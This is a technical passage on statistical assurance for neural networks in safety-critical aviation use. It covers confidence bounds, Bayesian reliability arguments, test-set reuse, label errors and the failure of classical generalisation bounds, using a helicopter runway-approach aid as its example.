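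Fields differ greatly in the confidence level they require. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) looked for requirements in IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems. The part on software did not mention confidence, and the part on hardware required more than 70% for failure-rate data, which means a δ below 0.3. For a 1% target, 120 inputs without a failure would be enough at 70% confidence, compared with 917 at 99.99%.

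### What δ adds to the chance of failure

To combine the network with sensors, displays and pilots in one calculation, a safety analyst needs a single probability that the network will fail on the next input. A limit with a confidence level attached doesn't fit into that calculation, so the analyst may be tempted to enter p_req and ignore δ.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright worked out what this leaves out. They wrote about conventional software, whose failure probability reliability engineers call the *probability of failure on demand*, a demand being an occasion on which the system has to act. Suppose an expert believes with probability 1 − x that p is at most y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case that fits this statement, p equals y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong, so

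P(failure on the next input) ≤ (1 − x)·y + x·1 = x + y − xy

With p_req for y and δ for x, the chance of failure is at most p_req + δ, less a tiny correction. If δ is 0.0001, it hardly matters for a target of 5%, since the total is 5.01%. But for a target of 0.00001, the total is 0.00011, which is eleven times the target, and almost all of it comes from δ. Collecting more data to lower y would not help, because even if the expert were 99.99% sure that the network never failed, the remaining 0.01% doubt would be ten times the target.

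The doubt must therefore always be smaller than the target, and Bloomfield and colleagues call this kind of reasoning "unforgiving". To treat 0.001 as a safe value, an expert who claims that p is below 0.0001 has to be 99.91% sure of that claim. To treat 0.00001 as a safe value, the expert would have to be more than 99.999% sure of whatever smaller value they claimed. Bloomfield and colleagues think it unlikely that real experts would express that much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

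A weaker form of the argument played a part in the approval of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B. In the early 1990s, its safety case required the software-based protection system to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted the weaker claim. At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that people were reasonably confident in one in 10,000, so one in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. By the formula, "reasonably confident" would have had to mean 99.91%, but no one quantified that confidence at the time. Extensive testing after the reactor was licensed supported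 one in 1,000 with high confidence.

Small doubts can also dominate experts' estimates of risk. Bloomfield and colleagues described a safety system to twelve specialists and asked how likely it was to fail on demand. Three were very sceptical. The other nine, as a group, were about 90% confident that the probability was below 0.01, but their answers implied an average of 0.01 because the remaining 10% of their belief was spread over much higher values.

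### From a frequency to a belief

Putting δ in place of x is a shortcut, because x is an expert's doubt about one particular system and δ is a frequency among datasets. Günther and Liggesmeyer avoid the expert. They consider a classifier that gives each input a score, and they assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. They calculate an upper limit U for the failure probability from the test data, and then treat failure as certain whenever the limit is false. Averaged over all possible datasets, this gives in simplified form

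p ≤ average of U + δ

This inequality needs no prior belief. But the developers have only one dataset and therefore one value of U, which Günther and Liggesmeyer use in place of the average. They acknowledge that this makes the result an estimate without a mathematical guarantee. In simulations where they knew the true failure probability, the estimate was too low in about 0.0006% of cases.

Their method also gives a reason for choosing one δ over another. A smaller δ reduces the second term but raises U, so they search for the δ that minimises the sum. The same idea works for a test without failures, where U is about ln(1/δ)/n and the sum is smallest at δ = 1/n. For 917 inputs, this gives a δ of about 0.0011 and a total of 0.85%, slightly better than the 1.01% from δ = 0.0001. To bring the total down to 0.00001, the developers would need about 1.5 million failure-free inputs and a δ of about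 0.0000007. They could not reach that target with δ = 0.0001, because δ alone would exceed it.

### The Bayesian reply

Both versions of the argument assume that if the bound is false, the network fails every time. That cannot be true of a network that has just passed a test on thousands of inputs, because a network with p = 1 would have failed on the first. In a Bayesian analysis, which uses this information, the assessor describes what is believable about p before the test in a *prior* distribution, then updates it with the results to get a *posterior* distribution. The chance of failure on the next input is the mean of the posterior, with no δ to add.

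The simplest prior treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k failures in n inputs, the chance of failure on the next input is then (k + 1)/(n + 2). For 58 failures in 7,284 inputs, this is 0.81%. The posterior probability that p is below 1.26% is 99.99%, which is almost the same limit as the exact binomial bound. With this prior, reading the confidence level as a degree of belief therefore causes little error.

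Bishop and colleagues give an example that fits the same prior. They say 4,602 failure-free demands justify 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001, provided that the tests accurately represent real use and testers recognise every failure. The exact binomial bound requires 4,603 such demands.

The flat prior is still an assumption, and a strange one for a safety assessor. It implies a 95% chance, before any test, that the network is worse than the 5% limit, and only one chance in 100,000 that p is below 0.00001. Few engineers would believe that of a carefully developed network. Most would also find it hard to write down a complete distribution that reflects what they do believe.

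*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. In the version by Bishop and colleagues, the expert makes one statement before the test, that p is at most y with probability 1 − x. Many priors agree with this statement, and the analyst looks for the one that gives the highest chance of failure after n inputs without a failure. It turns out to have only two possible values of p. It gives probability 1 − x to y itself and probability x to some larger value z. Let r be the odds, after the test, that p is z rather than y:

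r = x/(1 − x) · ((1 − z)/(1 − y))^n

The chance of failure on the next input is then (y + r·z)/(1 + r), and the analyst picks the z that makes it largest.

A larger z would do more harm on the next input, but the test is also more likely to have detected it. The worst z therefore lies between values just above y, which do little extra harm, and very large values, which the test would almost certainly have detected. It moves towards y as the number of successful tests grows.

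Take an expert who is 90% sure that p is at most 0.0005. With no tests at all, the worst-case chance of failure is 0.1, almost entirely because of the expert's 10% doubt. Bishop and colleagues calculate how it falls:

| Inputs without a failure | Worst-case chance of failure on the next input |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 |
| 10 | 0.00424 |
| 100 | 0.00089 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 |

After 1,000 successes, the doubt that made the earlier argument so strict has nearly disappeared. This addresses the p_req + δ problem well, but the result never falls below y, however many tests succeed. The expert has not specified how p is distributed between 0 and y, so the worst prior puts all of that belief at y.

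Bishop and colleagues get past the limit by letting the expert assign some probability to the software having no faults. If half of the expert's belief goes to p = 0 and the original 90% statement still holds, 1,000 successes reduce the worst case to 0.00019. They have in mind a simple program partly verified by formal methods. The argument seems unlikely to work for a network like the one in the example, because a single test failure proves that p is not zero, and that network had about 58 failures.

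A strong prior can also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. For the same target of 0.00001, an expert who is 90% sure beforehand that p is at most 0.000005 would need about 8,000 failure-free inputs by this method, compared with about 100,000 with the flat prior and about 1.5 million with the sum of U and δ. But 8,000 tests are far too few to show such a low failure probability on their own, so the safety case would rest mainly on whatever made the expert 90% sure.

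For ordinary software, that might be the quality of the development process or a good record in other uses. It is less clear what would count for a trained network. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply software reliability methods to classifiers and use two further kinds of evidence: how often each kind of input occurs in operation, and how stable the network's answer is when an input changes slightly. They estimate the probability of misclassification per random input and can state it as either an expected value or a confidence bound. Readers of a safety case need to know which one it contains, because only the bound has a δ.

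*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to tests in which some inputs failed. An expert divides the range of possible failure probabilities into intervals and says how likely the true value is to lie in each. Salako and Muhammad then derive the lowest probability, over all priors consistent with the expert's judgements, that the software will handle the next m demands without a failure. The worst prior again puts all of each interval's probability at one point. As the expert adds more and narrower intervals, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a complete prior.

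Salako and Muhammad stress that this conservatism is "relative, not absolute". The prior that gives the worst result for one question need not give the worst result for another, so an analyst can't use one pessimistic prior for every question. Bishop and colleagues likewise warn against estimating the chance of no failures in the next m demands as (1 − y*)^m, where y* is the worst-case failure probability for a single demand. The shortcut is conservative here, because uncertainty about p raises the average chance of a long run without failures, but it can make a system look much worse than the evidence implies.

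Both the Bayesian calculations and the classical bounds need independent test inputs. Salako and Muhammad note that there is often good reason to expect correlated software failures, and that in earlier studies even small departures from independence significantly affected conservative results.

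## When is a test set worth less than its size suggests?

Hoeffding's inequality requires 49,500 independent inputs for a margin of one percentage point at δ = 0.0001. At five inputs a second, a helicopter could record that many for the runway network in 2 hours and 45 minutes of flight. But those inputs would come from only a few dozen landings, in whatever weather occurred during the flight.

In Dalla Corte's design, the aid works over the last 10 km before the runway, which an aircraft covers in two to three minutes at 120 to 160 knots. One approach therefore yields roughly 600 windows, and 49,500 windows come from about 83 approaches. Errors on windows from the same approach tend to occur together, so a test set of 49,500 windows is worth less than one of 49,500 independent inputs.

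### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent inputs that would give the measured failure rate the same random scatter as the dependent inputs in the file. Survey statisticians, who have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, calculate it as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of inputs in each cluster (here, an approach) and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two inputs from the same cluster. The denominator is the *design effect*. It comes from adding up variances: the number of failures in a cluster has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, and each covariance is ρ times the variance. If ρ is zero, every window counts in full. If ρ is 1, each approach either fails throughout or succeeds throughout, and 600 windows are worth one.

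For 49,500 windows in clusters of 600, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Hoeffding margin at δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49,500 | 1.0 points |
| 0.01 | 7,100 | 2.6 points |
| 0.1 | 810 | 7.8 points |
| 1 | 83 | 24 points |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in the data, cuts the effective sample size by six-sevenths. The middle rows are only approximations, because the design effect describes the variance of p̂, while Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of extreme results. The developers would also have to estimate ρ from the same few approaches.

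They can avoid both problems by treating each approach as one observation. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, because the share of failed windows in an approach is always between 0 and 1. With 83 independent approaches the margin is 24 points, whatever the correlation within each approach. The average gives each approach equal weight, so if approaches differ in length, p has to be defined with the same weighting. The Chernoff bound also works for such averages and is much tighter here. For a network that fails on 0.8% of windows, it gives an upper bound of about 13% on the failure probability. This is still above the 5% limit, but about 330 approaches, or eleven hours of recording, would be enough at the same failure rate.

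Approaches can be dependent too, if they share a pilot, a runway or an afternoon's weather. The right unit to count depends on what will be new in operation. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) describes a competition whose test set had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from only seven people. It was one of the few competitions in the study where scores on one part of the test data poorly predicted scores on the rest. For a claim about new people, that test set is closer to seven observations than to 4,000.

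Overlapping windows cause a further problem if the developers shuffle them before dividing them into training and test sets. A test window may then share 59 of its 60 readings with a training window, and a network that has memorised the training data will do well on it. A search for identical inputs would miss this overlap, because no two windows are the same. The developers should therefore put all the windows from one approach in the same set.

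### Testing several models on the same data

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. In practice, developers often test several models on the same data and keep the best one. If they fix all K models before looking at any results, the correction is cheap. As with the |H| candidates of a learning algorithm, the chance of a false bound is at most K times as large, and Hoeffding's margin becomes

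ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

With 7,284 independent inputs and δ = 0.0001, the margin is 2.6 percentage points for one model, 3.2 for 100 models and 4.0 for a million.

Exact calculations allow even more models to be tested on the same set. Researchers commonly test on a set of 50,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated that 257,397 models with an accuracy of 75.6% could be tested on that set with a 95% probability that all the measured accuracies would be within one point of the truth. Hoeffding's formula would allow only about 550. They then showed that the true number is higher, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Two typical ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Accounting for this similarity allowed about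 four times as many models.

The correction fails if developers use the results to decide what to build next, which statisticians call *adaptive* reuse. The final model then depends on the test set, so the correction has to cover every model they might have built if earlier results had been different, not just the models they tried. A failure rate measured on n inputs can take n + 1 values, so after nine results there are up to (n + 1)⁹ possible tenth models. Replacing K with this number gives a margin of 7.9 points for 7,284 inputs, compared with 2.9 points for ten models fixed in advance. The margin for fixed models grows with √(ln K), but in the worst case the error under adaptive reuse grows with √K.

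Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how this can happen with an ordinary way to build a classifier. They generated a training set and a held-out set, each with 10,000 examples. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on fresh data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training set, and combined them by vote. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set and 50% on fresh data. Each chosen attribute matched the held-out labels slightly too well by luck, and the vote combined these small advantages into a large one. At δ = 0.0001, Hoeffding's margin is 2.2 points for a single fixed model and 3.1 points for 10,000 of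 them, but the held-out score was off by 13 points.

### Ways to reuse a test set safely

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, through which the analyst must access the held-out data. For each model, it compares performance on the training set and the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns only the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with some random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy results, it stops returning any results. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

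However, the guarantee requires too much data to serve as a safety margin. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, guaranteeing accuracy to within one point for 100 adaptively chosen models, at a significance level of 0.0001, would need about 230 million held-out inputs even if none of the models overfitted. Hoeffding's inequality requires 73,000 for the same guarantee if the 100 models are fixed in advance. Their experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, with a threshold of four points, so the reported accuracy could be wrong by about that much.

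In a simpler arrangement, which suits certification better, an independent body holds the test set, fixes the pass mark beforehand and tells the developers only whether each model passed. As long as every answer is "fail", the developers learn only that the test set is one that fails all the models they have submitted. Only one history of answers can precede the tenth model, so that model can be treated as if it had been fixed in advance, and ten attempts need a margin of 2.9 points instead of 7.9. Dwork and colleagues use the same principle in a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which can answer many yes-or-no questions as long as few of the answers are surprising. Developers would most like to see the measured rate and the inputs on which a model failed, but the arrangement breaks down if they see either.

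### How much overfitting happens in practice

Real developers seem to do much less damage than the worst case allows. Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants submit predictions for a test set. During a competition, Kaggle shows scores on the public part of the set, which participants can use to improve their models. The final ranking depends on a private part that they get no feedback on. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores should have been clearly worse.

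Among 34 competitions scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues found only three with large discrepancies between scores on the two parts of the test set. All three had unusual test data. One set came from only seven people, one had just 90 public examples, and one had two parts that were not comparable. In the other competitions, any overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. The best submissions had gaps larger than chance would easily explain, but these were also small.

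Recht and colleagues had already tested this in another way, by following the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image collection. Accuracy dropped, but Mania and colleagues report that the models that did best on the old sets also did best on the new ones. If years of reuse had caused heavy overfitting, the newest models should have lost the most. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) looks back on both studies and calls the results a deep surprise. Benjamin Recht co-authored both studies and Mania and colleagues' paper, but Yadav and Bottou also found no overfitting when they released a new test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

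Reusing validation data can still lead to overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best training settings and found some overfitting to the validation data in about 40% of them.

This evidence is less reassuring for safety than it looks, because a safety requirement needs an accurate failure rate, whereas researchers comparing models only need to rank them correctly. An error of one percentage point hardly matters in a competition where the best models are 75% accurate, but it would more than double the failure rate of a network that appears to fail on 0.8% of its inputs. The error may well be smaller for such a network, since rare failures leave less random variation to exploit, but the Kaggle study doesn't establish that. The study also doesn't cover test examples that leak into the training data. One leak can spoil a test set even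 if the developers use it only once, and no choice of K corrects for it.

### Wrong labels

The measured failure rate compares the model's output with a label that is supposed to be correct. If the label is wrong, a correct output can count as a failure, or a real failure can count as a success. Write a for the share of inputs with a false failure and b for the share with a hidden one. On average, the true failure probability is then

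p = p̂ − a + b

False failures make a good network look worse, which is inconvenient but safe. Hidden failures make a bad network look better.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, add the worst case to the bound. They assume that every wrong label hides a failure, so that

p ≤ U + p_lf

where U is the upper limit from the test and p_lf is the share of wrong labels. Their example is a network that looks for stop signs in images and may miss at most 0.2% of them. With 100,000 test images, perfect labels and 99.99% confidence, it must miss fewer than 149 signs. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, it must miss fewer than 64.

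Unlike ε, the label term doesn't shrink as the test set grows, so developers can't use this method to prove a failure rate below the rate of wrong labels. If 0.2% of the labels are wrong, this method can't show that any network meets the 0.2% target, even with a billion images and no recorded failures.

Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating p_lf from disagreements between labellers or from repeated measurements. That estimate also comes from a finite sample, so it needs its own margin. To show at δ = 0.0001 that no more than 0.1% of labels are wrong, somebody would have to check about 9,200 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes. Checking only the labels of the few apparent failures would take less work, but it would bias p̂ downwards, because it would remove false failures without finding the real failures that wrong labels hide.

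Well-known datasets have far more than 0.1% wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then showed all or a sample of the flagged examples to five people each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

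| Test set | Content | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 0.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 10.1% |

The average label error rate across all ten test sets was at least 3.3%. These figures are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had not flagged. But not all the labels counted as wrong are plain mistakes. Of the 2,916 in ImageNet, 1,428 had a clear replacement that most of the five reviewers agreed on, and many of the others belonged to images that were ambiguous or showed several objects. Even so, with labels as unreliable as ImageNet's, Kläs and colleagues' formula could not show a failure rate below 5%.

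In the worst case, a network makes the same mistakes as the labeller, and the test counts them as correct answers. Northcutt and colleagues found that networks do learn labellers' mistakes. On the wrongly labelled ImageNet examples, a large network called NASNet matched the original labels more often than the much smaller ResNet-18, but matched the corrected labels less often. If the same people label the training and test sets in the same way, the test can miss more of a more capable network's failures.

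The runway aid's labels are more reliable because they come from satellite navigation rather than human judgement. Each label is the helicopter's recorded position ten seconds later, which is normally accurate to within metres. The threshold is about 370 metres, so a small position error changes whether a prediction counts as correct only if the prediction misses by almost exactly that distance. Dalla Corte's remedy for noisy labels, a group of expert labellers, would suit the image network better. For the runway aid, checking the recordings for gaps and timing errors would be more useful.

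### Limits for small groups of inputs

For "critical" groups of inputs, Dalla Corte sets separate limits of 15% where a failure would be Minor and 7.5% where it would be Major. These are one and a half times the overall limits because, he argues, the aircraft spends little time in such conditions. The developers must define the groups before choosing the model. They then mark a group as critical if its failure rate is at or above the 80th percentile of all groups or if it contains less than 5% of the data. If a critical group exceeds its limit on the test set, they must remove those conditions from the ODD or go back to training.

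He does not subtract ε from these limits, and for small groups ε would be very large. The worst group in his six-group table, night with less than 1 km of visibility, has 96 examples and a failure rate of 4.8%. Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.0001 gives a margin of 23 points, or 25 if the bound has to hold for all six groups at once. The exact binomial bound is tighter, but with five failures in 96 inputs it still allows a failure probability of 19%. Even with no failures it would allow 9%, so no result on 96 inputs could show that the network meets the 7.5% limit.

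One of Dalla Corte's reasons for leaving out the margin is that the local limits are meant to find weak areas, not to guarantee the network's overall behaviour. That would be a good reason if the result only told the developers where to look, but it also decides whether a set of conditions stays in the ODD, and without a margin that decision depends heavily on luck. With 96 inputs, a network passes the 7.5% limit if it fails at most seven times. A network with a true failure rate of 10% in the group would pass about 24% of the time, while one with a true rate of 5% would be rejected about 11% of the time. These figures assume independent inputs, but 96 consecutive frames recorded at five per second would cover only 19 seconds of one flight.

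His other reason is that a small margin would require more examples from the rare groups, and the dataset would then no longer represent real operation. That is true of the raw failure rate, but the developers can correct for it by *stratified sampling*. They collect as many examples from each group as they need, measure each group's failure rate separately, and average the rates with the groups' shares in operation, w₁ to w₆, as weights. For this average, Hoeffding's margin becomes

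ε = √(½ · ln(2/δ) · (w₁²/n₁ + w₂²/n₂ + … + w₆²/n₆))

where n₁ to n₆ are the numbers of examples in each group. If each group's share of the examples equals its share in operation, this is the usual formula. Adding examples to any group can only reduce the sum, so extra night flights in fog do not harm the overall result.

By the Chernoff bound, a group with a failure rate of 4.8% would need about 1,500 examples to meet the 7.5% limit at δ = 0.0001. If the developers rely on ordinary operation, where 1.3% of inputs belong to the group, they will need about 117,000 inputs in total. With stratified sampling, they need only about 1,400 more examples from the group. They must also know the shares w₁ to w₆, for instance from flight records, and the extra examples must be a fair sample of the group. Fifteen hundred images from one foggy evening would not be enough, because the bound assumes the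 examples are independent.

If the developers can't get more data, they can use fewer, larger groups. The three smallest groups in the table together have 451 examples and about 14 failures. With 14 failures, the exact bound is 7.3%, just inside the limit, and a fifteenth would put it just outside. But the limit then applies only to the merged group's average failure rate, so a low rate at dusk could offset a high one at night in fog. The developers must also decide which groups to merge before they see the test results, because otherwise they could try combinations until one passed.

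If they can't collect enough data or justify a merger, they can remove the conditions from the ODD. Dalla Corte already allows this when a group's measured failure rate is above its limit. Removing them makes just as much sense when there are too few examples to show that the true rate is below the limit.

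## Why do classical bounds from training data fail for neural networks?

Test data are expensive, and the network can't learn from any approach that goes into the test set. With a bound based on training data, the developers could train on every flight they have, count the failures on those same flights and add a calculated ε. The bound would hold for every network in the family, so they could look at the results and retrain as often as they liked without correcting for reuse. It would also apply to the learning method, covering next year's retrained version if the new data come from the same source, whereas a test-set bound covers only one finished network. Kaindl and Kramer build their hazard calculation on a bound of this type, which adds to the training error a term that depends on the family of models, the training data and δ.

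A bound computed from training data must hold for every model that training could have returned, because the optimiser picks the model that performs best on the same data used to compute p̂.

### Counting the models in a finite family

The simplest case is a family with a finite number of models, |H|. The correction for testing K fixed models on one set applies here too, with K replaced by |H|. For m training examples, Hoeffding's margin becomes

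ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

Applying this to the runway network requires counting its weights. Dalla Corte specifies ten input features, two layers of 64 *gated recurrent units* (GRUs), an ordinary layer of 64 neurons and two outputs. A GRU layer processes the 60 readings in order, carrying a memory from each to the next. It has three sets of weights. Each set connects the layer's inputs and its own 64 previous outputs to its 64 cells, with one constant (a bias) per cell.

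| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First GRU layer | 3 × 64 × (10 + 64 + 1) | 14,400 |
| Second GRU layer | 3 × 64 × (64 + 64 + 1) | 24,768 |
| Ordinary layer | 64 × (64 + 1) | 4,160 |
| Outputs | 2 × (64 + 1) | 130 |
| Total | | 43,458 |

Some software libraries use a second bias in each GRU layer, which brings the total to 43,842 and changes the results below by less than 1%.

A computer usually stores each weight in 32 bits, so the network has 43,458 × 32 = 1,390,656 bits and the family has at most 2^1,390,656 members. The formula uses only the logarithm of this number, ln|H|, which is about 964,000. The term for the confidence level, ln(2/δ), is 9.9 at δ = 0.0001, so δ hardly matters.

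| What the bound covers | ε with 50,000 examples | Examples for ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model on held-out data | 1.0 points | 49,500 |
| All networks with 1-bit weights | 55 points | 151 million |
| All networks with 8-bit weights | 155 points | 1.2 billion |
| All networks with 32-bit weights | 310 points | 4.8 billion |

Recording 4.8 billion windows at five per second would take about 30 years of uninterrupted approaches, and that would be enough only if overlapping windows counted as independent. With 50,000 examples, the bound allows the failure probability to exceed the training failure rate by 310 percentage points, which makes it vacuous. The bound would be the same for an excellent network, so it doesn't show that this one is bad.

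The figures assume that the examples are independent, that the developers chose the architecture before seeing the data, and that training could have produced any combination of weights. Breaking the second assumption would make little difference here, because choosing among 1,000 architectures of the same size after seeing the data would add only 6.9 to ln|H|.

The third loosens the bound most. Many combinations of weights give the same network. For example, reordering the 64 units in each of the three hidden layers yields about 10^267 identical copies of every network. Removing these copies would reduce ln|H| by only about 616 out of 964,000.

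If a network has no failures on the training data, the tighter formula |H|(1 − ε)^m < δ applies. This reduces the number of examples required for ε = 1% to 96 million. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives an upper limit of 99.9999996% for the failure probability, which is technically not vacuous but too weak to be useful.

The same calculation can show how large a family of models the bound allows. If a network has a training failure rate of 0.8% and the limit is 5%, the margin can be at most 4.2 points. With 50,000 examples, the family can then contain about 2^240 models, roughly the number that seven 32-bit weights can express. The bound would be good enough if the developers could describe their trained network in 240 bits, using a code they had fixed beforehand. Compression bounds start from this idea.

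### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting models fails if the weights are real numbers, because the family is then infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the number of models with the number of ways the models can label a set of points. A family *shatters* a set of points if its models can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of those points. The *VC dimension* v is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points that don't lie in a row, but they can't shatter any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3 even though there are infinitely many lines.

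One standard form of the resulting bound is

ε = √((8/m) · (v · ln(2em/v) + ln(4/δ)))

where e is 2.718… and v is at most 2m. To get a small ε, the developers need many more examples than the VC dimension.

*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives the size of such bounds as proportional to dh/√m for ordinary layered networks with depth d, width h and m training examples. This corresponds to a VC dimension that grows roughly with the number of weights times the depth. For five layers of 1,024 neurons and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, dh/√m is about 21, and any bound above 1 is vacuous. The constant of proportionality would change this figure but is unlikely to bring it below 1. The runway network is recurrent, so this rule doesn't apply to it directly. If its VC dimension were equal to its number of weights, 50,000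 examples would give a margin of about 360 points, even worse than the finite count.

VC dimension has to cover the worst possible set of inputs. *Rademacher complexity* uses the inputs the developers actually have:

R = E[ max over h of (1/m) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Each σᵢ is the result of a coin toss, +1 or −1, and each model h outputs +1 or −1. (If there is no best model, the maximum becomes a least upper bound.) For each set of coin tosses, one looks for the model that agrees with them best, and R is the average agreement. It is close to 0 for a family that can't follow random labels, and it is 1 for a family that can reproduce any labels on these inputs. With confidence 1 − δ, every model in the family then satisfies

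p ≤ p̂ + R + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.0001, the last term is only 3 percentage points, so whether the bound is useful depends on R. One can roughly estimate R by training the network on random labels and seeing whether it learns them.

### Networks that learn random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several standard image networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which belong to ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. They kept the architecture, the learning rate and the other training settings the same. The new labels had no relation to the images, so one might have expected training to stall.

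It took only somewhat longer than usual. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached these accuracies without any explicit measures against overfitting:

| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The networks could also fit images whose pixels were pure noise. A larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, although nobody had adjusted its training settings for the task. For these networks, zero training error was compatible with almost any failure probability. As Zhang and colleagues corrupted more of the CIFAR-10 labels, the training error stayed at zero while the test error rose steadily to 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

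The experiment rules out bounds that depend only on the family of networks, the inputs and the number of examples. Such a bound must give the same ε for true and random labels, because changing the labels changes none of these. The real gap for random labels is about 90 points, so a valid ε must be at least that large, even for true labels, where the real gap is about 14 points. Bounds based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both have this problem, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that R is about 1 for many such networks. They find the same problem with *uniform stability*, which measures how much the result of training can change when one example is replaced. In its usual form, it doesn't depend on the labels either.

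Developers restrain their networks in training, for instance by penalising large weights (*weight decay*) or switching off random neurons (*dropout*). These measures help, but contrary to the usual defence, they don't explain why the networks generalise. With both in use, the network still learned 91% of the random labels on ImageNet. With true labels, the small Inception network lost only about three points of test accuracy when Zhang and colleagues removed weight decay and the random cropping of images.

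Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising takes surprisingly few weights. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any desired outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction goes like this:

1. Use d weights to project each input onto a line, so that the n inputs land on n different points.
2. Give each of n hidden neurons a threshold on the line, with one threshold just below each point. A neuron is active only for points above its threshold.
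3. Choose the n output weights from left to right. The first sets the output for the first point. The second corrects the output for the second point and leaves the first alone, because its neuron is inactive there, and so on.

For 50,000 windows of 600 numbers each, this takes 100,600 weights. The runway network has fewer than half as many, so the theorem doesn't show that it could memorise 50,000 windows. The classical bounds still fail for this smaller network, as the 310 points show.

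### Bounds based on the size of the weights

A useful bound may still be possible despite the random-label results, because training on real data may reach only a small, well-behaved part of the family. The bound would then need to cover only that part. Researchers tried to describe it by the size of the weights, their distance from their random starting values, and the network's *classification margin*. The classification margin is the amount by which the score for the correct class exceeds the highest score for any other class, and it is unrelated to the safety margin ε.

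The resulting bounds have the form

p ≤ (share of training examples with a classification margin of at most γ) + ε

where γ is a positive threshold, and in one version ε is proportional to

(B · d · √h) / (γ · √m) · (product of the layers' norms) · (distance from the starting weights)

B is the length of the longest input. The *norm* of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, so the product of the norms limits how much a small change in the input can change the network's output. The distance from the starting weights is measured relative to these norms. A network that classifies its examples by a large margin, and whose weights have not moved far, has a smaller ε. Unlike VC dimension, this quantity can differ between networks trained on true and random labels, because it depends on the trained weights.

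Nagarajan and Kolter checked how such bounds behave as the number of training examples, m, grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until 99% of the examples had a classification margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.43. But with more examples, the weights moved further from their starting values, and the product of the norms grew in proportion to m. This growth outweighed the √m in the denominator, so the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, with sixteen times as much data, the test error would fall to about 30% of its former value and the bound would become 6.6 times as large.

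A bound that grows with more training data is worse than one that is merely large, because a developer who collected more data to reduce the safety margin would increase it. The problem doesn't occur in every setting. These networks updated their weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports no strong evidence for a less worrying explanation, that the networks' scores have sharp bumps around the training examples, which would inflate the classification margins only there.

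### An example in which every uniform bound fails

All the bounds so far rely on *uniform convergence*, which requires p̂ to be close to p for every model in a family at the same time. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which no choice of family makes this method work.

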